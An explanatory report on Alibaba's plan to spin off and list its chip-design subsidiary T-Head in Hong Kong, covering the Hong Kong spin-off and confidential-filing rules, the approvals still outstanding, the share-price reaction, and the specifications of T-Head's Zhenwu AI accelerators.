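# Alibaba's plan to list its chip unit T-Head in Hong Kong

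## What did Alibaba announce in November 2026?

On 10 November 2026, Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, announced that it plans to list its subsidiary T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange as a separate company. T-Head designs chips for data centers, which house the servers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI) models. Alibaba said that the exchange had agreed to the separation and that T-Head had filed a confidential application on 11 September. Alibaba expects to keep control of T-Head after the listing. It has not said how many shares investors will be able to buy, at what price or when, and T-Head had published no accounts at the time of the announcement.

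Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging the chip research unit of DAMO Academy, its research institute, with C-Sky Microsystems, a chip designer it bought that year, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). Alibaba still owns all of T-Head.

### Basic terms

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which investors can trade the shares on an exchange. The buyers' money goes to whoever sells the shares, which can be the company issuing new ones or an existing owner selling some of its own.

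Alibaba plans to list its chip subsidiary, T-Head, separately in Hong Kong while keeping control of it. A subsidiary is a company that another company, the parent, controls, usually by holding more than half of the votes. In Hong Kong, the term "spin-off" includes the separate listing of a subsidiary whose parent is already listed and keeps control. In the United States, it often means that a parent hands all its shares in a unit to its own shareholders and gives up control.

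T-Head would issue H shares, which are shares of a company incorporated in mainland China that trade in Hong Kong. Alibaba's own Hong Kong shares are not H shares, because Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. T-Head is subject to mainland company law, which affects several of the terms below.

T-Head has drawn the most attention for its AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does many of these multiplications at once, while a general-purpose processor does fewer at a time but handles a wider variety of tasks. Developers use accelerators for training, which means building a model from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests.

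T-Head designs chips but does not manufacture them. It sends detailed design files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. Investors in T-Head would be buying into its engineers, designs and software. How many chips it can sell depends on how much production it can secure from foundries.

### The terms of the listing

Alibaba gave the fullest account of the terms in a notice to the Hong Kong exchange, *建议分拆平头哥于香港联合交易所有限公司主板独立上市* (2026) ("proposed spin-off and separate listing of T-Head on the Main Board of the Hong Kong exchange"). It also furnished the notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an exhibit to a Form 6-K, which foreign companies with US-listed shares use to report important news.

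The applicant is T-Head (Shanghai) Technology Co., Ltd. Before it could apply, Alibaba needed the exchange's permission to spin it off under HKEX's *Practice Note 15*, which covers listed companies that want to list a subsidiary separately. The same principles apply to overseas listings, so Alibaba could not have avoided this step by listing T-Head in another market. The exchange confirmed that the spin-off could proceed, and on 11 September T-Head submitted Form A1, the application form that starts a Hong Kong listing. Alibaba did not give a date for the confirmation, but it wrote that T-Head "therefore" filed, so the confirmation must have come on or before 11 September.

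The exchange has told Alibaba that it may spin off T-Head, but has not yet decided whether T-Head may list. Yicai Global correctly reported that T-Head had "successfully filed" for a listing, but this means only that it has applied. The exchange's Listing Committee must still approve the listing, and T-Head must also complete a filing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission. Alibaba and T-Head have yet to make their own final decisions, and Alibaba warned its shareholders that the spin-off may not happen.

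If the listing goes ahead, the public in Hong Kong will be able to apply for shares in a public offering, while institutional and professional investors will receive shares through a placing, in which banks sell larger blocks directly to chosen buyers. Alibaba calls the two together a "global offering", which is the conventional term, but *Alibaba wins waiver from giving shareholders guaranteed chip unit IPO shares* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that the plan mentions no US portion.

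Alibaba expects its percentage stake in T-Head to fall but expects T-Head to remain a subsidiary. It did not specify whether T-Head will issue new shares or Alibaba will sell existing ones. New shares look more likely, because Alibaba noted that Chinese law imposes a lock-up, a period during which holders may not sell, on shares that exist before the offering. Issuing new shares would reduce Alibaba's percentage stake without Alibaba selling any. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if T-Head had 100 shares, all owned by Alibaba, and issued 15 more to outsiders, Alibaba would own 100 of 115 shares, or about 87%, and T-Head would keep the money.

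Alibaba's shareholders will have to compete with other investors for shares in the T-Head offering, though they will still hold an indirect interest through Alibaba's remaining stake. Practice Note 15 normally requires a parent to give its shareholders an "assured entitlement" to shares in the unit, either by distributing some of the unit's existing shares to them or by giving them priority in applying for shares in the offering. The exchange waived this requirement at Alibaba's request. Alibaba, which is also listed in New York, argued that an entitlement for its American shareholders would force T-Head to conduct a US public offering and file a registration statement with the SEC, at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. It also argued that the lock-up and other constraints of Chinese law would make it impractical to distribute existing T-Head shares.

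The notice gives a rough idea of the spin-off's size relative to Alibaba. Hong Kong's listing rules classify a company's deals by comparing them with the company on measures such as assets, revenue and market value. Alibaba expects the highest of these ratios to be below 5%, so the spin-off would not count as a "discloseable transaction", which requires a fuller announcement. The ratios cover only the part of T-Head that Alibaba gives up, so the whole of T-Head could be worth more than 5% of Alibaba.

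### What remains undecided or undisclosed

Alibaba said it had not finalized the size or structure of the offering, or how far its own stake will fall. The only limit on that reduction is that T-Head is expected to remain a subsidiary, which ordinarily means Alibaba keeps more than half of it. The notice contains no valuation or timetable.

The announcement also contains almost nothing about the business. Rijo found no figures in it for T-Head's revenue, profit, assets, headcount or customers. Alibaba described the unit in one line as a "leading provider of full-stack data center chips", where "full-stack" means that its chips cover more than one job inside a data center. Much of this information is missing because the filing was confidential. A company that applies openly in Hong Kong publishes a draft prospectus, including its accounts, when it files, while a confidential applicant can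 wait until a later stage.

Some figures in circulation come from sources other than Alibaba's disclosure. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *阿里巴巴分拆平頭哥香港上市獲聯交所同意* traced two of them to a 9 November report by IFR, a Reuters capital-markets publication. IFR cited unnamed people who expected T-Head to list in 2027 and raise at least $2 billion to $3 billion. The report appeared a day before Alibaba's disclosure and was right that a Hong Kong listing was in preparation, which gives its sources some credibility. But Alibaba has confirmed neither the date nor the amount. It has not settled the size of the offering, and both figures could still change considerably.

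### From the January reports to the filing

Bloomberg News had reported the plan almost ten months earlier, on 22 January 2026. Citing unnamed sources, it said Alibaba intended to turn T-Head into a standalone business partly owned by employees, as a first step towards an IPO. Digital Look's summary of the story, *Alibaba mulling IPO for chip unit T-Head*, added that the timing and valuation were unclear and that Alibaba had not commented.

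Other outlets soon published similar reports. In *Alibaba clears public listing plan for chip unit T-Head*, Cheng wrote for the technology site KrASIA that Alibaba had decided on 22 January to support an independent listing, a firmer claim than Bloomberg's. *Alibaba plans spinoff of chip arm T-Head amid AI boom* (Caixin Global, 2026) reported that a source close to the company had confirmed the spin-off plan to the Chinese financial magazine Caixin. Bloomberg, KrASIA and Caixin did not name their sources and may all have spoken to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Caixin also cited the precedent of Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had filed on 2 January to list its own AI chip unit, Kunlunxin, in Hong Kong and also meant to keep its unit as a subsidiary.

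In March, Alibaba began releasing information about T-Head's progress, including that its chips had reached mass production, according to Yicai Global. In June, T-Head's registered capital, the sum its owners commit to pay into the company, rose from 300 million to 1 billion yuan. Cao (2026), in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*, described the increase of roughly $100 million as the first injection in more than three years. The increase is weak evidence about the listing. A parent may strengthen a subsidiary's capital before offering its shares to outsiders, but Alibaba was also spending heavily on AI hardware and had reason to fund its chip designer anyway. The figure also doesn't indicate T-Head's market value, which depends on what a buyer would pay.

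T-Head also had to become a joint stock company, one whose capital is divided into shares of equal value, because only that type of mainland company can issue H shares. Alibaba said in the notice that T-Head had completed the conversion, but didn't give a date.

The January reports have proved right about the planned listing, but not yet about employee ownership. On 10 November, Alibaba described T-Head as a wholly owned subsidiary, so employees held no shares in it on that date. Alibaba may have dropped or postponed the idea, or it may have promised staff shares that T-Head has not yet issued. A prospectus would normally settle the question, because it has to state who owns the company and describe any employee share scheme.

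Sixty days passed between the filing on 11 September and the disclosure, by Rijo's count, and Alibaba did not explain the interval.

### The share price

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell by about 3% on 10 November, too early to be a reaction to the spin-off announcement. Trading in Hong Kong ends shortly after 16:00, and the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经) reported the news at 20:41, according to the time stamp on its *阿里巴巴：拟分拆平头哥于香港联交所主板独立上市* (2026). The IFR report of the day before may have contributed to the fall, but a general decline did not, since the Hang Seng Index of large Hong Kong stocks gained 0.44% that day and the Hang Seng Tech Index 1.08%, according to *港股收评* (2026) by the financial site CNFOL (中金在线).

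The first market reaction came in New York, where Alibaba's American shares turned from a loss to a gain of nearly 1% in pre-market trading, according to 新浪网's *阿里巴巴美股盘前上涨！平头哥启动港股上市，国内AI芯片龙头独立资本化* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina. Few shares trade before the regular session, so such a small move is weak evidence of how investors saw the news. Digital Look noted a 4% pre-market rise in January, which coincided with the Bloomberg story. The difference would make sense if, by November, investors had already priced in a listing and learned little from the formal confirmation.

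Hong Kong investors had their first chance to respond on 11 November. Alibaba's shares closed 0.98% lower, according to *港股收评* (2026) from the financial site JRJ (金融界). The Hang Seng Index fell by the same percentage, and several other large technology companies fell further, including Tencent (1.96%) and the delivery company Meituan (3.51%). It is hard to see any effect of the announcement in that day's prices.

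| Hong Kong session | Alibaba | Hang Seng Index | Hang Seng Tech Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November (before the announcement) | about −3% | +0.44% | +1.08% |
| 11 November | −0.98% | −0.98% | −1.41% |
| 12 November | −6.76% | −1.26% | −2.36% |

Alibaba's shares fell 6.76% the next day, 12 November, nearly three times the fall in the technology index, as JRJ reported in 金融界's *港股收盘* (2026). The Hong Kong broadcaster Now, in Now財經台's *【港股收市】恒指跌307點 阿里急瀉6% 領展績後彈高3%* (2026), attributed the drop to investors' worry that events at Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI accelerators, would affect the supply of chips to China, and to their waiting to see what valuation T-Head's listing would bring. Such explanations, written within an hour or two of the close, are informed guesses. The worry about Nvidia was new and bore directly on a company that runs large data centers. Uncertainty about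 T-Head's value was just as great on 11 November, when Alibaba moved with the market, so it can hardly explain most of the fall by itself.

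## How does a Hong Kong spin-off work, and which approvals remain?

The Hong Kong stock exchange has permitted T-Head's separation from Alibaba, the first stage of a spin-off. T-Head still needs approval from the exchange's Listing Committee and a completed filing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC).

The table gives the steps in their usual order. The last known position is the one in Alibaba's notice of 10 November.

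| Step | Who acts | Where T-Head stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spin-off proposal under Practice Note 15 | Alibaba | Done |
| Permission to spin off | The exchange | Obtained by 11 September |
| Form A1 with a draft prospectus | T-Head and its banks | Filed confidentially on 11 September |
| Questions about the draft | The exchange and Hong Kong's securities regulator | Probably under way, but not public |
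| CSRC filing | T-Head and the CSRC | Incomplete on 10 November, no completion known |
| Hearing | The Listing Committee | Approval outstanding on 10 November, no hearing known |
| Near-final prospectus made public | T-Head | Due only after the hearing |
| Final decisions, prospectus, pricing and trading | Alibaba, T-Head and their banks | Still to come |

### The tests in Practice Note 15

The parent starts the process by sending the exchange a proposal, which the exchange judges against the tests in HKEX's Practice Note 15.

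The parent must keep enough of its business to meet the ordinary listing requirements on its own. The exchange excludes the parent's stake in the subsidiary from this test because it doesn't want one business to support two listings. It can excuse a parent that misses the profit requirement solely because of a significant market downturn, but only if the parent's combined profits from three of its last five financial years are at least HK$80 million. Alibaba would keep its e-commerce and cloud businesses, so it would easily meet the requirements.

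A parent must also normally wait three years after its own listing before spinning off a business, because its investors bought shares expecting it to keep developing the businesses it had at the time. Alibaba's shares have traded in Hong Kong since November 2019, so it has met this requirement.

The independence requirement is harder to meet for a chip designer that developed inside a much larger company. The exchange wants the subsidiary's business to be clearly separate from what the parent keeps. The two companies may share directors, but the subsidiary's management must act for all of its shareholders when their interests conflict with the parent's. The subsidiary should also handle its own essential administration, although the exchange is flexible about shared services such as company secretarial work.

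The exchange also looks at dealings between the two companies. Alibaba would be T-Head's controlling shareholder, and Hong Kong's listing rules treat business between a company and its controlling shareholder as "connected transactions". These generally require disclosure and, above certain sizes, a vote by the other shareholders, who could lose money if the terms favoured Alibaba. Suppose T-Head sold Alibaba 10,000 accelerators a year and cut the price of each by 1,000 yuan. T-Head would lose 10 million yuan of revenue, and Alibaba would save the same amount. If outsiders owned 13% of T-Head, they would bear 1.3 million yuan of the loss and get nothing back unless they also owned Alibaba shares. The exchange therefore has to be satisfied that the companies will conduct such dealings properly and that the relationship won't be too difficult to monitor.

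The spin-off must also bring clear commercial benefits to both companies and must not harm the parent's shareholders. The subsidiary has to explain the benefits in its prospectus.

Alibaba's shareholders will not vote on the spin-off if it stays at its expected size. They must vote if any of the size ratios reaches 25%, or if the rules on connected transactions require it. Alibaba expects its highest ratio to be below 5%. If a vote were needed, any controlling shareholder with a material interest in the spin-off would have to abstain. Alibaba would also have to give shareholders full details and appoint an independent financial adviser that has no role in selling T-Head's shares.

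The last test is the assured entitlement to shares in the subsidiary, which the exchange waived for Alibaba. Practice Note 15 provides two ways to avoid it. Minority shareholders can vote to give up the entitlement, or a parent whose subsidiary is listing outside Hong Kong can argue that it would not benefit the company or its shareholders. T-Head is listing in Hong Kong, and Alibaba reported no vote. Alibaba instead asked the exchange to relax the rule, as it had in 2025 for Banma, its car-software affiliate. In that case, it argued that a shareholder meeting would be too onerous and noted that shareholders might refuse.

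### What the exchange's clearance means

By confirming that Alibaba may proceed, the exchange accepted its proposal under Practice Note 15 and opened the way for T-Head's application.

The exchange has not yet decided whether T-Head meets the requirements for a new listing or whether its draft prospectus is adequate. The clearance doesn't bind the CSRC or oblige Alibaba to go ahead. Alibaba's logistics arm, Cainiao, received the same clearance, according to TipRanks' *Alibaba intends to spin-off Cainiao by way of separate listing*, but Alibaba withdrew that listing in 2024.

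T-Head may still face questions about its independence from Alibaba after the clearance. Under Practice Note 15, the Listing Committee applies the independence tests when it considers the subsidiary's listing application.

### Form A1 and the listing requirements

T-Head files Form A1 and a draft prospectus, which the exchange calls an Application Proof, through a sponsor. The sponsor is a licensed firm, usually an investment bank, that checks the company and vouches for the application.

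T-Head has to meet the same requirements as any other new applicant. On the ordinary route, applicants generally must have a trading record of at least three financial years and pass one of three financial tests, according to *Hong Kong spin-off listings*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May. One test requires a profit of at least HK$35 million in the latest year, among other conditions. A company without profits can qualify on revenue if its market value is at least HK$4 billion.

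Hong Kong also has a route for "specialist technology" companies, designed mainly for businesses too young to pass the ordinary tests. Since July 2026, companies that pass those tests have also been able to choose it. Alibaba hasn't disclosed which route T-Head chose, and outsiders can't work it out without T-Head's accounts.

### Confidential filing

Until July 2026, most applicants in Hong Kong had to publish their draft prospectus when they applied. The exchange allowed confidential filing only for biotech companies, specialist technology companies and some companies already listed overseas, and granted waivers to others case by case. On 24 July it opened the option to all new applicants, as RTHK's *HKEX expands confidential IPO filing option for all* (2026) reported.

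T-Head filed seven weeks later. It could use the general option, so its confidential filing doesn't show that it applied as a specialist technology company.

Besides its accounts, a confidential applicant keeps its main customers and its description of the risks private. It can also wait to name the banks that will coordinate the offering. HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026), the paper in which the exchange announced the July changes, explains when this privacy ends. After the hearing, the applicant must publish a near-final prospectus, known as a post-hearing information pack (PHIP). It must do so no later than the earliest of these events:

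- The applicant first gives a preliminary prospectus to institutional or other professional investors.
- The banks start bookbuilding, the process of collecting orders from large investors.
- The applicant publishes similar information overseas, if it is also listing there at about the same time.

The public may never see the draft that T-Head submitted in September, in which case investors couldn't see what it changed in response to regulators' questions. One respondent to the exchange's consultation suggested requiring applicants to release their original drafts with the PHIP, but the exchange declined because readers might not know which document to rely on.

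Most respondents (88%) supported the wider reform. Supporters argued that early publication exposes strategies and technology to competitors, and that the United States, Britain and Singapore don't require it. Some opponents replied that early publication gives analysts more time to study a company and gives applicants a reason to submit better drafts. HKEX answered that the PHIP is more reliable than an early draft, and that investors would still have enough time to read it. But HKEX declined to set a minimum period between the PHIP and the start of the offer.

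The opponents' concern about time applies strongly to T-Head, because investors may not see its revenue and profit until shortly before they have to decide whether to buy. T-Head could give them more time by voluntarily publishing a draft prospectus.

As a new applicant, T-Head can't release publicity material about a share offering in Hong Kong until the exchange has reviewed it. If T-Head releases material without that review, the exchange can stop work on the application until the company withdraws the material, and can then delay the listing to let the publicity's influence fade.

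### Why did Alibaba wait two months?

The July changes allowed Alibaba to stay silent after T-Head filed on 11 September. Practice Note 15 previously required a parent to announce a spin-off application by the time the subsidiary submitted Form A1. Under that rule, Baidu disclosed on 2 January that its chip unit, Kunlunxin, had filed confidentially the day before, according to China Securities Journal (中国证券报). When the exchange opened confidential filing to all applicants, it also deferred the announcement of spin-off applications to the PHIP stage.

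T-Head had not reached that stage by 10 November, because the Listing Committee had not yet approved its listing. Alibaba therefore disclosed the application earlier than the new timetable required, and the timetable can't be the reason it chose that day.

The most likely trigger is IFR's 9 November report. Separately from the listing rules, Hong Kong's securities law requires a listed company to promptly disclose inside information, meaning information that would probably have a material effect on its share price. A company can generally withhold news of an unfinished plan while the plan stays confidential, but a leak can end that protection.

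The timing fits, but Alibaba has not explained it. Alibaba made no similar announcement after Bloomberg's report in January, although T-Head had not yet filed then. The spin-off is also small relative to Alibaba, so the filing may not have been inside information.

The announcement doesn't require T-Head to publish its draft. The exchange used to have an express power to demand publication if an applicant failed to keep its filing confidential, but it gave up that power in July.

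### Regulators' questions and the CSRC filing

After an application arrives, the exchange's staff read the draft prospectus and send questions to the sponsor. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission also receives the application and can raise questions or object. The company answers and revises its draft, often several times.

The application can go to a hearing once the draft is ready and the company has the approvals it needs from other authorities, according to HKEX's *Main Board* progress report on new applications. T-Head's CSRC filing therefore has to come before the hearing.

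The CSRC's rules for overseas listings, in force since March 2023, also cover Hong Kong. A mainland company must file with the CSRC within three working days of submitting its listing application, so T-Head's deadline would have been 16 September. The CSRC then has 20 working days to finish the process once it has all the documents. It can take much longer, because the days the company spends supplying missing information don't count.

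T-Head can't list until the CSRC confirms that its filing is complete. Alibaba's notice gives no date for the filing. The CSRC normally publishes the names of companies that have filed, but a confidential applicant can ask it to delay publication, so T-Head could have filed even if its name isn't on the public list.

### The Listing Committee hearing

The Listing Committee consists mostly of people from outside the exchange, including investors, company executives and professional advisers. It can approve an application, attach conditions, ask for more information or refuse. It considered 133 listing applications in 2025, up from 80 in 2024, according to HKEX's annual report on the committee's work.

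The exchange rarely rejects an application outright. Its progress report showed no rejections for 2026 to date and one return, which means the exchange sent an application back because it was not substantially complete. Since July, the exchange has published its reasons for each return and the names of the advisers who prepared the documents, so even a confidential applicant has a strong incentive to file a careful draft. The low number of rejections is weak evidence of T-Head's chances, because a company in difficulty can withdraw its application or let it lapse before the committee decides.

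An application is normally valid for six months, which would take T-Head's to 11 March 2027. But on 21 August 2026 the exchange announced a temporary waiver that extends eligible applications to 12 months, according to HKEX's progress report for *GEM*, its market for smaller companies. If T-Head meets the conditions, its application could run until 11 September 2027, giving it more time for the 2027 listing that IFR's sources expect. If the application lapsed before the listing, T-Head could file again with updated accounts.

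### From the hearing to the first trade

If the committee approves, T-Head can publish its PHIP and its banks can start taking orders from large investors. T-Head and the banks set the final price based on how many shares these investors want at different prices. T-Head also issues its prospectus, the legal document investors use to decide whether to buy, and opens the public offering in Hong Kong for a few days. It then allocates the shares, and trading begins soon after.

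Alibaba and T-Head can still stop the listing during this period. The Listing Committee's approval allows T-Head to list but doesn't guarantee that investors will buy enough shares at a price Alibaba will accept.

### Could the September 2026 proposals change anything?

On 21 September, ten days after T-Head filed, the exchange proposed further changes to its rules on spin-offs and other company deals. It accepted comments until 30 November. The main changes for spin-offs would be:

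- **Self-assessment.** Some parents could judge for themselves whether they comply with Practice Note 15, without asking the exchange first. 证券时报 (Securities Times), a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that the parent would need a market value of at least HK$10 billion and revenue of at least HK$1 billion. The business it keeps would have to account for more than half of the group's revenue and assets.
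- **A shorter wait.** The waiting period after the parent's own listing would fall from three years to one. The exchange still sees a reason for a wait but thinks three years may be too strict, because a company's business and its need for money can change after it lists. Companies with a secondary listing in Hong Kong, and some with primary listings in two markets, would be exempt, according to 金融时报 (Financial News).
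- **No assured entitlement.** The exchange would abolish the requirement for all spin-offs. It considers the rule complicated and doubts that it always brings shareholders a real benefit, especially when the subsidiary lists outside Hong Kong, as 证券时报's *港股制度要变，分拆上市限制期，3年→1年* (2026) explained.

These changes would make little difference to T-Head's current application. Alibaba is large enough to qualify for self-assessment, but it already has the exchange's permission. It has also passed the three-year wait and obtained a waiver from the entitlement. The exchange also proposed raising the threshold for a shareholder vote from 25% to 50% for most deals, but Alibaba is far below both.

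The exchange plans to bring the new rules into force soon after it publishes its conclusions. For the July changes, it published its conclusions roughly two to three months after the consultation ended. At the same pace, it would publish its conclusions on the September proposals in late January or February 2027, possibly before T-Head lists. T-Head might then have to meet new disclosure requirements for spin-offs, depending on how the exchange treats applications already in progress.

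Another part of the proposals could matter more to T-Head once it is listed. Companies with regular connected transactions generally have to set an annual monetary limit on them. The exchange wants to let companies set the limit as a percentage of revenue or another audited figure when the transactions generate revenue in the ordinary course of business. It argues that fixed limits can quickly become outdated when sales volumes and prices change. If T-Head sells many chips to Alibaba, a percentage limit would let those sales grow with the rest of its business without new limits. But outside shareholders would have a less definite ceiling on T-Head's dealings with its parent.

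## What does T-Head make, and how good are its chips?

T-Head designs AI accelerators, server processors, and chips that connect them to each other and to stored data. It sells the accelerators under the name Zhenwu. The first widely used model has similar specifications to the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules for China. T-Head says its newest model, the V900, is several times faster, but it has not published the chip's arithmetic speed and does not plan to mass-produce it until early 2027. As of early December 2026, there were no known independent tests of any Zhenwu chip.

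### Origins

Alibaba had little experience with hardware when it formed T-Head from C-Sky and DAMO Academy's chip team in 2018. Cheng said T-Head designed chips for Alibaba's cloud business rather than for a broad market. Its engineers could see which tasks took up the cloud servers' time, so they didn't need months to collect requirements from outside customers.

T-Head's first chip, the Hanguang 800, came out in 2019 and handled only inference. Alibaba reported a speed of 78,563 images a second and used the chip in its search systems during the Singles' Day shopping festival. That result is weak evidence of T-Head's position today, because large language models need far more memory and communication between chips than image processing does.

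Around 2020, T-Head began work on a more general accelerator, which it calls a parallel processing unit (PPU). It had finished developing and validating the chip by early 2023, according to Cheng, but kept it out of public view. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed the specifications in September 2025. T-Head officially unveiled the chip as the Zhenwu 810E and published its specifications on 29 January 2026 (Chen, 2026, *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip*). The design was about three years old by then.

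### The product range

Besides the Zhenwu accelerators, T-Head designs the Yitian line of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a server's ordinary software and pass work to its accelerators. The Yitian 710, from 2021, was T-Head's first server chip based on designs from the British company Arm, according to *Optimization of Armv9 architecture general large language model inference performance* (2024). Alibaba Cloud uses it for video encoding, scientific computing and gaming. Alibaba said the 710 beat industry benchmarks by 20%, but Cheng noted that the company didn't name them.

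T-Head plans to launch two successors to the Yitian 710, the Yitian 720 and 730, in the third quarter of 2027. Wu (2026) reported in *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* that the 730 will use a processor core T-Head designed itself. T-Head expects each core to do up to 1.4 times as much work per clock cycle as a core of the 710. That is a modest gain over a chip that will be six years old, though the overall improvement will also depend on the new chip's clock speed. A later model, the Yitian 750, should be able to connect directly to Zhenwu accelerators.

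Two other products move data. ICN (Inter-Chip Network) is T-Head's own system of fast links between accelerators, and the ICN Switch is a chip that routes data among many of them. The Panmai smart network card connects a server to the rest of the data center and takes over some of the work of handling network traffic. Panmai is easy to confuse with Panjiu, the servers that Alibaba Cloud builds around T-Head's chips.

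T-Head launched the Zhenyue 510 in 2023. It is a solid-state drive controller, which manages where the drive writes data and how it reads the data back. Outside the data center, T-Head makes small Yuzhen chips for connected objects. TrendForce's *Alibaba Chip Unit T-Head Reportedly Eyes Spinoff & IPO* (2026) relayed a report that T-Head had shipped hundreds of millions of Yuzhen chips.

T-Head's current range does not appear to include XuanTie, Alibaba's line of processors based on RISC-V. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a list of basic commands that any company can design processors to follow without paying for a license. XuanTie began at T-Head, but DAMO Academy now runs it, so buyers of T-Head's shares may not get a stake in XuanTie. DAMO launched the XuanTie C950 for cloud computing in March, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026).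 In October it presented a design for cars, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics* (2026).

### Why memory and links matter as much as arithmetic

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, an accelerator has to move weights from its memory to its arithmetic circuits. If the memory delivers them slowly, the circuits sit idle.

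Nvidia's older A100 accelerator has 80 GB of memory and can read about 2 TB per second from it, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Reading the full memory once takes about 40 milliseconds. If a model's weights fill the memory and every token requires all of them, the chip can produce at most about 25 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 TB per second, which would raise the limit for the same model to about 60. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip processes many tokens together, as in training or when an operator serves many users at once and reuses each weight for all of them.

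This is why accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. HBM2e is an older generation than HBM3.

The amount of memory also determines how many accelerators a model needs. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, give a formula for the minimum, which in simplified notation is:

cards ≥ (P × b + W) ÷ (u × M)

Here P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bytes per parameter. W is the working memory the model needs while it runs. M is the memory on each card, and u is the share of that memory the software can use, typically 0.8 to 0.9.

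The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 2,000 GB. The 810E has 96 GB of memory, so the weights alone require at least 21 cards. If the software can use only 80% to 90% of each card's memory, the minimum rises to between 24 and 27. Running the model also requires working memory, partly for stored records of conversations, which grow with the length of the text and the number of users.

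The next table repeats the simple calculation, with every card completely full of weights, for T-Head's three current accelerators.

| Size of each parameter | 810E (96 GB) | M890 (144 GB) | V900 (216 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes (16 bits) | 42 cards | 28 cards | 19 cards |
| 1 byte (8 bits) | 21 cards | 14 cards | 10 cards |
| Half a byte (4 bits) | 11 cards | 7 cards | 5 cards |

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides parts of the network into "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, since all the experts must stay in memory for later tokens. Memory therefore matters even more relative to arithmetic in these models.

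Alibaba's customers have run into this limit. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* warn that one version of its software leaves less working memory when a single 810E server runs DeepSeek-R1 in a 16-bit format. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 1,342 GB of the 1,536 GB in a 16-card server. Alibaba Cloud recommends an 8-bit version of the model, which halves the memory the weights need.

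When a model is spread across several cards, the links between them affect its speed. The cards often split a single calculation and have to exchange partial results before any of them can continue. Xu and colleagues explain that this happens repeatedly for every token, so small delays add up and users wait longer for an answer. At one byte per parameter, the two-trillion-parameter model in the example doesn't fit on a 16-card 810E server, so at least two servers would have to exchange results throughout each answer.

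### The Zhenwu accelerators

Chip designers usually state arithmetic speed in teraflops (TFLOPS), or trillions of operations per second. The figure depends on the number format. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 four. Shorter numbers are faster to process and use less memory, but they are less precise. Developers often use longer formats for training and shorter ones for inference, although FP8 training is also common.

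| | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unveiled | January 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| 16-bit speed | None published; perhaps 119 TFLOPS | 600 TFLOPS, basis unclear | None published |
| FP8 speed | None known | None known | None published |
| FP4 speed | None known | None known | None published |
| Memory | 96 GB HBM2e | 144 GB HBM3 | 216 GB, type not known |
| Memory bandwidth | None known | None known | None known |
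| Link speed per chip | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Availability | For rent on Alibaba Cloud | In commercial use in large servers | Mass production planned for first quarter of 2027 |

The lack of a memory bandwidth figure for the 810E is a serious gap, since bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate answers. The 810E uses HBM2e, the same generation of memory as the A100, which reads 2 TB per second from 80 GB. At the same bandwidth per gigabyte, the 810E would reach about 2.4 TB per second, but T-Head may have made different design choices.

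The 810E's arithmetic speed is also uncertain. BestHub's *Alibaba's PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800* described a China Unicom data center project with 16,384 T-Head cards and a combined speed of 1,945 petaflops, or about 119 teraflops per card. BestHub is a minor technology site and didn't state the number format, so this is only a rough indication.

T-Head unveiled the M890 on 20 May 2026 and said it had three times the performance of the 810E. According to TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026), it natively supports formats from FP32 to FP4. Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* gave its FP16 speed as 0.6 petaflops and called that comparable to the A100.

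These two statements are hard to reconcile, because the A100's normal 16-bit speed is 312 TFLOPS. It reaches about 600 only with "structured sparsity", which lets the chip skip numbers that developers have set to zero in a regular pattern. Many models don't use it. If T-Head's figure also assumes sparsity, the M890's normal speed is about 300 TFLOPS. That would be 2.5 times the estimate for the 810E, fairly close to the claimed factor of three, whereas 600 would be five times the estimate. The lower figure seems somewhat more likely, although this conclusion relies partly on BestHub's numbers.

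T-Head presented the V900 on 22 September at Apsara, Alibaba's annual cloud conference. T-Head claims the chip has three times the performance of the M890. Alibaba's chief executive called it the most powerful AI chip in China, but Downing (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that the company hadn't given even a theoretical speed. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether "three times" refers to the same number format on both chips or to a particular task. Memory and link speed increase by only half, so tasks that depend mainly on either may speed up by much less.

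T-Head has also changed how the V900 handles short numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 values. The newer MXFP8 and MXFP4 formats compensate by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor, so the same few values can represent very large or very small quantities. The V900 supports more types of scaling factor and more block sizes than before, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026). This should help models stay accurate at low precision, which would make inference cheaper.

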